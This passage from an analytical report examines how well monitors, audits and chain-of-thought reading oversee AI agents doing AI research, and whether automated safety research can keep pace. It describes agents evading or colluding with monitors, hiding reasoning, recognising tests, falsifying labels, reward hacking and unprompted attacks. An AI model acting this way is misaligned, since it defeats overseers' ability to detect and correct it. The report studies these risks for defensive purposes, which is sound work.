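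If this pattern holds, a company that upgrades its monitors whenever it upgrades its agents can keep the miss rate roughly steady, though harm would still grow as the agents did more work. A company that keeps an old monitor to save money should expect the miss rate to rise as well.

Monitors also did better when they could read the agent's reasoning. The share of successful side tasks they caught rose from 52% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain may have been smaller for Claude because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, though monitors were also catching Claude more often to begin with. These figures include METR's July 2026 corrections. The study's original summary put the gain for GPT-5 at more than 50 percentage points, roughly twice the corrected gain. The gain also depends on models continuing to reason in text that a monitor can follow.

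The catch rates are averages over several monitors, some of them weak, and a company would presumably use a strong one. GPT-5, used as a monitor, caught nearly every successful run on the longer and more obvious side tasks. Weak monitors sometimes missed what the agent had done. Most other monitors described it accurately but often rated it as not suspicious enough to flag, so better instructions might help. METR thinks a person would have been suspicious of some behaviour that even the strongest monitors did not flag, which is a reason to keep people involved.

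The study's limitations could bias the results in either direction. METR had not trained the agents for this test, and few of them tried anything sophisticated, so monitors might catch less of what a more practised agent does. But METR had not put much effort into the monitors either. Some transcripts were too long for the older monitors to read, and METR scored these as zero, including 23% of the runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest monitor. The thresholds are also imprecise, because only about six of the 120 innocent runs determine where a 5% threshold falls. In the worst cases, the resulting confidence interval was about 50 percentage points wide.

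A 5% false alarm rate would also be hard to manage at a company's scale. If the 10 million weekly actions in the example above made up 100,000 runs, people would have to read about 5,000 harmless runs a week. Anthropic blocks only one action in 47,000. The two rates are not directly comparable because one counts runs and the other counts actions, but a monitor that raised so few alarms would probably catch less than METR's monitors did.

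More recent evidence suggests that monitoring is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same work, adds that a monitor reading only actions missed more of the newest models' attempts than of earlier models'. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

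This fits METR's finding about relative strength if AISI's monitor improved less than the agents did. A better monitor might then reverse some of the decline. The problem would be worse if the newest agents were also harder for equally capable monitors to catch. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that nobody can contain what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

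### When the overseer is the weaker system

A company might use a weaker model as its monitor because that model costs less, or because the company does not trust its newest model to check copies of itself. If AI systems continue to improve, human overseers will also be less capable than the systems they oversee.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on OpenAI's website, reports that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it uses more computation on each judgement. A company can also replace the agent with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The paper found that such a model can match a larger one's capabilities and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power overall. Both approaches take extra money and time, which a company in a race may not want to spend.

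Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how quickly oversight fails as the overseer falls behind. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it, and scored both with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated d points above its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

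A lead of 400 points gives a 91% chance of winning.

A model's general capability is different from its skill at a particular kind of oversight. Engels and colleagues assumed that this skill stays flat while a model is too weak to do the task at all, rises in a straight line with general capability, and flattens again once the model has mastered the task. The line can be steeper for overseers than for the models they oversee, or the reverse. When it is steeper for overseers, oversight gets easier as both improve.

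They fitted these curves to four games played by language models: a debate, the party game Mafia, a simulated wargame, and a game in which one model hid a flaw in computer code and another tried to find it. The code game is the closest of the four to AI research.

Engels and colleagues used the curves to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a final model 400 points more capable than the first overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the wargame.

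Whether smaller steps help depends on the task. Suppose checking is easier than deceiving, so an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable model. If it oversees a model 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears and it succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Four steps of 100 points are slightly worse than two, at 52%, because there are more chances to fail. If the overseer starts with no advantage, even splitting the gap into two steps hurts. A single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps both succeed less than 6% of the time.

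These results depend on the strong assumptions that a single number can represent each model's general capability, that every game has a clear winner, and that the stronger model always tries to win. Most research agents are trying to do their job, so a 10% success rate in the code game does not mean that a weaker monitor would miss 90% of ordinary problems. The overseer in a game has fewer resources than a company, which can run the code, restrict what the agent may do, and check the agent's account against other records. The results are more informative about how oversight changes as the difference in capability grows than about how often monitors would miss problems in practice. They give little reason to expect a chain of AI overseers to solve the problem on its own.

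### Shared blind spots and collusion

If one monitor misses some harmful actions, a company can add another. For two monitors A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose two monitors, A and B, each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, B misses 10% of what A missed, so only 1% of harmful actions get past both. But if B misses half of what A missed, 5% get past both.

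More monitors may not help much with the remaining 5%. Suppose the overlap exists because some harmful actions are invisible to every monitor of this kind, and the monitors miss the rest independently. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and both miss the same 5%, about 4.7% must be invisible to all of them. A third monitor would then reduce the share that escapes from 5% to about 4.7%. If all the mistakes were independent, it would reduce the share from 1% to 0.1%.

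Running the same reviewer model again does not supply specialist knowledge that it lacks, so repeated checks can fail, as they did in *The Specification as Quality Gate*. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may likewise share the agent's misconceptions. If the agent misunderstands a statistical method, the monitor may accept the faulty analysis.

Models from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots with the models they monitor, though developers train on much of the same public text. Conventional software differs more from the monitored models. A rule that blocks an agent from deleting other teams' files applies however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds. The security monitoring that caught AISI's incident also did not have to judge what the agents were trying to do.

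Extra monitors also produce extra false alarms. If each monitor in the example wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and people review everything that either one flags, they could receive almost 20,000 false alarms a week instead of 10,000. They would also see between five and nine more harmful actions. The extra review might be worthwhile for an action that could ruin a major training run, but probably not for routine edits.

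Collusion is a different problem, because a colluding monitor recognises the harmful action and does not report it. This is most worrying when the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model. If training has given the model a goal that conflicts with its developer's, both copies have that goal, and the monitor may fail when the developer most needs it. The monitor could still be excellent at catching unintentional errors, so a good record on those would not rule out collusion.

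For now, this is mainly an argument about what could happen. Some agents in AISI's July incident benefited from accounts that earlier agents had left behind, but none of them was assigned to monitor the others.

An older or weaker monitor may be less likely to collude with a strong agent, but it is also less able to understand what the agent is doing. A copy of the agent would understand more but may be more likely to collude. A company could use both and have people review the cases where the monitors disagree, though this would miss harmful actions that the weaker monitor did not understand and the copy chose not to report.

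### Who checks the monitor

If a third AI system checks the monitor, people then need a way to check the third system. They can avoid an endless series of checkers by testing the monitor on cases where they already know the answer.

The most natural check on the monitor, reading a random sample of the actions it did not flag, works badly when harm is rare. In the example with 10 million actions, the monitor misses ten harmful ones each week. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged actions would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the company would have to read about 2.6 million.

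Artificial harmful actions avoid this problem, because the company decides how many to include. If it adds 200 and the monitor flags 180, the catch rate for that kind of action is 90%, give or take about four percentage points. The company can also measure the blind spots two monitors share by counting how many of the 200 both miss. But these results apply to real misbehaviour only to the extent that the artificial actions resemble it, and the company can include only the kinds of failure it has thought of.

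Real transcripts are hard to label. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* notes that it is often very difficult to tell from a model's output or behaviour whether the model did something undesirable. Researchers therefore use rules of thumb, which produce wrong labels and make the estimates less reliable. If a person and a monitor both mistake a harmful action for a harmless one, the company will record the monitor's decision as correct.

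Training a monitor on human verdicts could teach it the reviewers' mistakes. Højmark and colleagues found that models can learn to side with whoever grades them. A monitor rewarded for agreeing with reviewers may learn to flag only the harms they would recognise. It would then agree with people more often without getting better at catching what they miss.

Someone also has to check that the monitor is running. Anthropic has a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests about biology, but from May 2025 to April 2026 it never ran on the system that collected feedback from contractors, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting intended for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the labels that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the conversations it had kept, then had people examine 62 that the model rated as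 high risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

A better classifier would not have helped, because Anthropic had left the contractor system out of an earlier risk review. That classifier monitored people's conversations with a model, but a monitor for agents could fail in the same way. A coverage figure of 100% has the same weakness, because it can include only the systems the company remembered to count.

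Outside assessors might notice such omissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But outside assessors also use AI monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that METR relies on them to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform in its tests. METR therefore also has to find out what its monitors miss.

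## Whether AI work stays readable

An AI agent's work could be easier to audit than a human researcher's because the agent leaves far more for monitors to read. It can leave logs, a chain of thought, and activations (the numbers its network computes internally at each step), whereas a person's thinking leaves little trace beyond notes and messages.

These records have already been useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. A policy expert quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would probably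 have caught the attack.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought is informative. First, nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each word or part of a word through a fixed number of layers, so they can do only so much calculation before they have to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Second, models have been bad at keeping information out of this text, even when asked to. Either of these could change in future models.

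The records are also useful only to those who can see them. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that some of Anthropic's strongest models omit the reasoning by default. Automation could therefore make research easier for a company to audit without making it easier for outsiders.

### The Loss of Oversight study

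In *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined what current oversight depends on. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. By oversight they mean the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties, whether by auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use or investigating an incident. This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it leaves out the power to act on the findings.

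They concluded that oversight depends on properties that current AI systems happen to have and may lose:

| Property | Oversight that relies on it | How it could erode |
|---|---|---|
| Models reason in readable text | Monitoring, including for reward hacking | Models reason internally, or the text stops reflecting their reasoning |
| Harmful actions look harmful | Monitoring of actions alone | Tasks become harder to understand and harm becomes subtler |
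| Models rarely game tests | Audits before release | Models recognise tests and change their behaviour |
| Memories and messages are text | Monitoring and incident investigation | Models store memories as numbers, or keep learning between sessions |
| People can interpret a model's internal concepts | Audits of activations | Training produces concepts that people do not share |

The study identifies more than twenty routes by which oversight could degrade. The researchers rated the likelihood and severity of these themselves rather than polling the experts. In the summary Taylor posted online, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. The highest severity means the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight with no clear fallback. According to the summary, chain of thought is the most informative source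 today but is under significant pressure, and gaming of tests already threatens some audits.

The researchers are unsure about any particular route and base their conclusion on all of them together. For example, if twenty independent routes each had a 10% chance of occurring, there would be an 88% chance of at least one occurring. But the real routes share causes, such as more capable models, so they may well occur together or not at all. If they did occur together, several safeguards that seem separate would fail at once. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

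UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text, and whether watching and restricting an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed about how much companies can learn from honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and whether a model trained to be honest would stay honest in ordinary use. Taylor personally rates current oversight as "Not great, not terrible", and AISI thinks existing methods largely work on today's systems.

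The study recommends that companies measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, how far its internal concepts shift during training, and how well it can evade monitors. Companies should also forecast whether the properties behind their safety claims will last. To preserve those properties, they should keep the most informative sources out of training and save enough detail to reproduce an incident. The proposed fallbacks include more realistic tests, training for honesty, and methods that read activations directly, but none is yet mature enough to compensate if current methods fail.

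### Reasoning that leaves out what matters

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still mislead. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen and how to test for each:

- A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. Researchers can slip a hint into the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words reveal little about that computation. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the model's performance suffers as expected.
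- The model may encode information in its choice of words, which is called steganography. Researchers can reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording mattered.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported "a substantial decrease" in how much monitors could learn from the model's reasoning. In one set of tests, a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer. For most lengths of reasoning, the second model did worse with Astra than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

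Most of the overall decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When its reasoning was as long as Sol's, the difference largely disappeared in several tests. It remained in others, including one on health questions, where the researchers' intervention changed Astra's answers but its reasoning gave seemingly independent reasons for them. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, while those that saw only actions and answers did better, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the hint.

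Astra may write less partly because it needs to write less. AISI tested models on competition maths problems without letting them write any reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol reached that rate only on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Competition problems are also unusually self-contained, so the result does not show that, without writing out its reasoning, an agent could make any research decision that takes a person half an hour. Still, monitors can no longer rely on difficult steps appearing in the text.

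Astra also has more control over how it writes its reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated the lack of such control as reassuring. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When it was told to think about anything except a trivia question, it described a quiet room and then answered the question correctly. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but saw no sign that it could hide the reasoning it needed for hard tasks.

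Other companies' models have changed less. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. After accounting for length, Google DeepMind found no more control in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Reasoning outside ordinary language

Training that rewards only the final result does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. The reasoning can become a private shorthand, and AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of its predecessors. People could still generally follow it, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. AISI also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later steps of a task. This would be especially a problem in AI research, where agents may work for hours. When OpenAI published the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language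 interpretations".

To track this drift, Davies and Bearman want companies to publish a readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). An AI grader would assign the scores after researchers had calibrated it against human ratings. Google DeepMind already reports something similar, saying that Argon is harder to monitor than past models but that its reasoning is still legible.

A change in the network itself could reduce readability more. In a looped transformer, text passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything, and the intermediate results are numbers that people cannot read. Kahn reports that studies have found looped models matching ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. OpenAI reportedly used this design in part of Astra, and its researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible.

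If a network has L layers and runs a block of k of them r times, the number of layers a token passes through is

depth = L + (r − 1)k.

Raschka cites Nanbeige, a small model that runs all 22 of its layers twice, for a depth of 44. He considers the alarm overblown because looping is much like building a deeper ordinary network. His argument is fair for two passes, but with fifty passes the same model would have a depth of 1,100. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that the depth of Astra's reported design is bounded, but describes it as a step towards hidden reasoning. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

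### Models that recognise tests

An audit is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would in real work. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate q. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the audit will measure

measured rate = (1 − a)q.

A model that recognised half the tests, and behaved well in those, would appear to misbehave half as often as it does. An auditor who knew the share of tests recognised could correct for this if recognition were random. But a staged opportunity to misbehave may look suspicious because it is so tempting. The model might then recognise every test in which it would otherwise misbehave, and the audit would find no misbehaviour.

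Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

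More realistic tests help show whether a model's behaviour has really improved. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's own coding sessions and had each model take the next turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol when those cases were excluded. This suggests that much of the improvement is real, unless Astra also recognised tests without writing that it had.

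Models sometimes recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized". The standard measurements rely on what a model writes, so shorter reasoning could lower the measured rate of recognition even as the actual rate rises. Models can also mistake reality for a test. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then took actions they should not have taken.

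### Records too long to read

Even readable text is little help if there is too much of it. If reading an agent's record took as long as producing it, OpenAI's agents in August 2026 would have left each researcher about three days of reading for every day at work.

People therefore rely on summaries, which may leave out what matters. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* warns that an agent's account of its own work makes reviewers more likely to accept the work. Over months, agent-written code and documents also become reviewers' standard for what is normal. If the agents share a blind spot, it can become part of that standard.

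Summaries may also be missing. When UK AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the expected reasoning summaries never arrived. The institute has since released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate. It also lets them check their interpretation against the original transcript, which they can't do with a summary alone.

### Whether automation speeds up the loss

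Agents that do AI research may help design the next models, so they can directly affect how readable those models are, and can make them less readable without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent has to reduce the computing used in training and keeps any change that improves its score. If a looped network performs as well as an ordinary one with half the computing, the agent will keep the looped network, even if it is less readable, unless the score also counts readability.

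An agent told to reduce the number of flagged transcripts could do similar damage by training the next model to avoid suspicious passages in its reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising such passages can teach models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

Agents may also write the software that produces the records. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that oversight is no longer an independent safeguard if AI systems help build the monitors and logging systems that watch them.

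A lab could set limits that its agents may not trade away. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends tracking opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of calculation a network can perform without writing anything in readable text. Redwood notes that this depth can be calculated before training begins, so a lab could reject a design before paying to train it. Redwood also wants outsiders to verify the figures for strong unreleased prototypes, because companies can abandon an unreadable design more cheaply at that stage.

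A depth limit would not prevent every loss of readability. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in the network's design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without writing out its reasoning. A lab can detect such changes only by testing the model during or after training.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" because models are getting better at managing their own reasoning and at working without it, and because agents increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI tries not to train the reasoning itself, so that models have no incentive to hide things there, but it has to supervise many of these messages. If these problems come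 with general progress in AI, automated research will bring them sooner, even without agents proposing less readable designs.

Automation could also speed up the search for replacements. Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning text with monitors trained on its activations. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internals already indicates that the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes another approach, training models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. A model trained this way might learn to look transparent only in training, so Taylor and colleagues want companies to keep some sources of evidence out of training as a check.

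Without deliberate limits, automation will probably favour efficiency over readability. Pachocki observes that current methods improve easily measured abilities fastest, and the cost of computing is much easier to measure than how well people understand a model. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. But it released Astra despite the decline so far, arguing that the model behaved better than its predecessor.

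### Why mathematics is easier to check

In mathematics, people can trust a result without being able to read the work behind it. Several major AI proofs in 2026 came with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. But they don't need to know how the AI found the proof, whether its chain of thought was honest, or whether it suspected it was being tested. The proof's length also matters little, because the program checks every step.

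Nobody may understand a proof even after it has been checked, but people can work on understanding it afterwards. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The same month, the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened an internal Anthropic model's proof refuting two other standard assumptions.

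Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean, because its claims are about what happens when someone trains or runs a model. Researchers can't prove from axioms that a new mix of data will make a model better at coding. They have to try it, and the result may depend on the model's size or the choice of test. Pachocki calls the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science" and says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise to new situations.

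Many of the most important claims are also too vague for a program to check. It could verify that an evaluation script averages its scores correctly, but not that the questions measure honesty. Even for a faster GPU kernel, a proof could show that it computes the same function as the old one, but not that it speeds up real training.

The nearest substitute for a proof checker is to repeat the experiment. This works well for small studies, but repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original, whereas checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it. For its most expensive results, a lab therefore has to rely more on the record of how its agents reached them.

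## Using AI to automate safety research

Agents can do safety research as well as the research that makes models more capable. Automation might then supply the oversight that it makes necessary. This argument for a narrowing gap has three premises:

1. The AI systems that speed up capability research also speed up safety research.
2. Safety research produces better tools for oversight.
3. Those tools arrive before people need them.

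Much of the debate concerns alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Automating it matters, according to Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, because human safety researchers are slow and scarce. If AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety work still depends on them, they will probably run out of time unless someone holds capabilities back.

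### What automated safety research has achieved

Automated auditing tools check models for misbehaviour without a person having to write every test. Anthropic uses one of them, Petri, to measure faults such as deception. A researcher describes the behaviour to look for. One model then invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation.

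Agents can also do research of their own. The problem Anthropic gave its agents in April 2026 was a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels some data, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured how much of the difference between the two models a method recovers:

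performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

S is the strong model's score after training with the method, W is the weak model's score, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of it in five days, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

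The test was not fully independent because some agents hacked the reward. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the result that happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Still, the best method also worked on maths and coding data that the agents had not optimised for, while a second method worked on maths but failed on coding.

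The researchers also tried one of the better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their way of eliciting the model's judgements was too crude. One attempt with one method is weak evidence that such results cannot carry over, and no evidence that they do.

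In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gave agents the more practical job of training small models out of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. The leading method for each fault reduced it on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

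As a human baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see their results and try again. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Per hour, an agent used about $4 of model time, not counting the GPUs, while the human researchers received $150.

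In the test that came closest to using a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, they tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. This result is much more encouraging than the one from April because a slightly weaker model did useful safety work on a stronger one.

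But the score came from Petri audits, which the agents were optimising for. In the experiments on small models, the researchers had instead reserved Petri as an independent check. So the 65% may partly reflect training for the audit, and the comparison with the released model probably overstates how well the agents did.

These results support the first premise for problems that come with a score. A second version of the August study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). People still chose the faults and built the tests, and Wen and colleagues expect that work to become the bottleneck as agents take over proposing and running experiments. The overall speedup in safety research depends on how much of it people can turn into problems with a score.

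### Why safety is harder to measure

Safety research can narrow the oversight gap by making models misbehave less, which reduces the need for oversight, or by helping people notice misbehaviour, which increases the capacity for oversight. The August study mostly did the first and Petri does the second, but in both cases someone has to know whether the result is real.

Results in capability research are often easy to check. If an agent claims to have made training faster, an engineer can run the new code and time it. It is harder to check a claim that a new method cuts deception from 20% of test conversations to 5%. The score could be the same whether the model had become more honest, had learned to recognise the tests, or still deceived people in situations the tests do not cover. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that automation may speed up safety research less than capability research.

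Chen and colleagues tried to prevent some of these problems. The agents never saw the test questions, and in the Opus experiment the researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. They also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agents reran the same model hoping for a lucky score, but in some they copied a test's format into the training data and planned how to make this sound innocent to the monitor. None of the 39 is among the methods the study reports. However, the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

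The check for side effects was also fairly coarse, because the test was too small to distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but these methods still passed. A company that relied on such a check could make its models noticeably less useful without realising it.

Some faults have no test, so an agent has no score to improve. These faults may be new, or too rare in today's models for anyone to have studied. Others may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. An agent can test hundreds of ideas if each experiment takes 30 minutes, but far fewer if each takes a week. Chen and colleagues expect safety research to keep improving, but worry that it will improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

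Even good individual results are hard to combine into a verdict on whether a model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent tried to sabotage it. One reason is that many studies may rely on the same mistaken assumption.

Suppose, for example, that a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Agents then carry out ten studies. Each would certainly give a reassuring result if the model was safe, and would do so half the time if it was not. All ten are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to

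(1/2)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on a false assumption about how models work, and so would be reassuring whether or not the model was safe. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%. Another hundred studies with the same assumption would hardly change this figure, however easily agents could produce them.

Human researchers also share assumptions and make many mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to find. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. They may also make mistakes no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested what the test is about.

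Scientists usually discover their errors when later experiments fail. This way of finding errors still works for many faults in today's models, because a company can find and correct them after release. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a model so capable that releasing it based on a wrong assessment could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed the error. Capability researchers can learn from failure more safely, because a failed attempt to make a model more capable rarely has such consequences.

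### Trusting safety research done by AI

Using AI to automate safety research appears circular. People want AI systems to do this research because they do not know how to make AI trustworthy, but they would have to trust those systems to accept the results. The problem could also carry over from one generation of models to the next, because if AI systems wrongly rate their successor as safe, that successor may then help assess the model after it.

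The standard reply is that checking research can be much easier than producing it. People can judge a proof or an experiment without trusting whoever produced it. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. If that holds more widely, people can use work from a system they do not fully trust.

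Carlsmith thinks this reply works best where the question is whether a number went up, as in much capability research. It works fairly well for what he calls normal science, where experiments and mathematics can show that a claim is wrong. It works worst for conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the argument. His main example is philosophy, and he notes that people have a poor record of settling such questions.

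Much of alignment research is normal science in this sense. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating that part first, then using the extra research to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. If this works, people rely at each stage only on work they already know how to check, so the process isn't circular.

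Critics of the essay object that normal science needs conceptual judgement too. A repeatable experiment can still measure something other than what its designers believe. For example, a test of honesty might actually measure how cautiously a model phrases its answers, and repeating it would not reveal the mistake. Carlsmith answers that what matters is how people can check an idea, not how hard it was to come up with. Once somebody suggests the test measures caution, researchers can design an experiment to find out.

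This answer is convincing when an agent does raise the problem, but weaker when the agent reports that it has found none. A person can check a flaw that an agent points out, but would have to search for flaws themselves to confirm that the agent missed nothing. Safety assessments depend heavily on reports that a search found no dangerous behaviour, which are useful only if the search was good.

Deliberate deception would make all of this harder. An agent with hidden goals could sabotage research in ways reviewers were unlikely to notice. It could also hold back its best ideas, and reviewers would not discover this by checking the work it submitted. Carlsmith hopes that such agents will not arise, or that people will detect them. He thinks getting good research out of them anyway is possible but frightening.

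People can at least test how well their checking works. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents, and people assisted by them, work on research problems that scientists have already solved but that the agents could not have seen in training. They also propose having one team of agents hide errors in a collection of papers while people and other agents look for them. These tests don't require trusting the agents because the answers are known, but they would not show how well people check research that no human can understand.

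The circularity objection is therefore weakest for individual tools and strongest for the final decision to trust a model. A company can test a new monitor on harmful actions it has planted, even if an AI designed the monitor. But it has no comparable test of whether the monitor and everything else the company knows justify concluding that the next model is safe to use.

### How fast safety research has to go

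Suppose that without automation the need for oversight would rise by d units a year and the oversight achieved by a units. If automation multiplies the first rate by c and the second by s, the gap narrows only when

s × a > c × d, or s/c > d/a.

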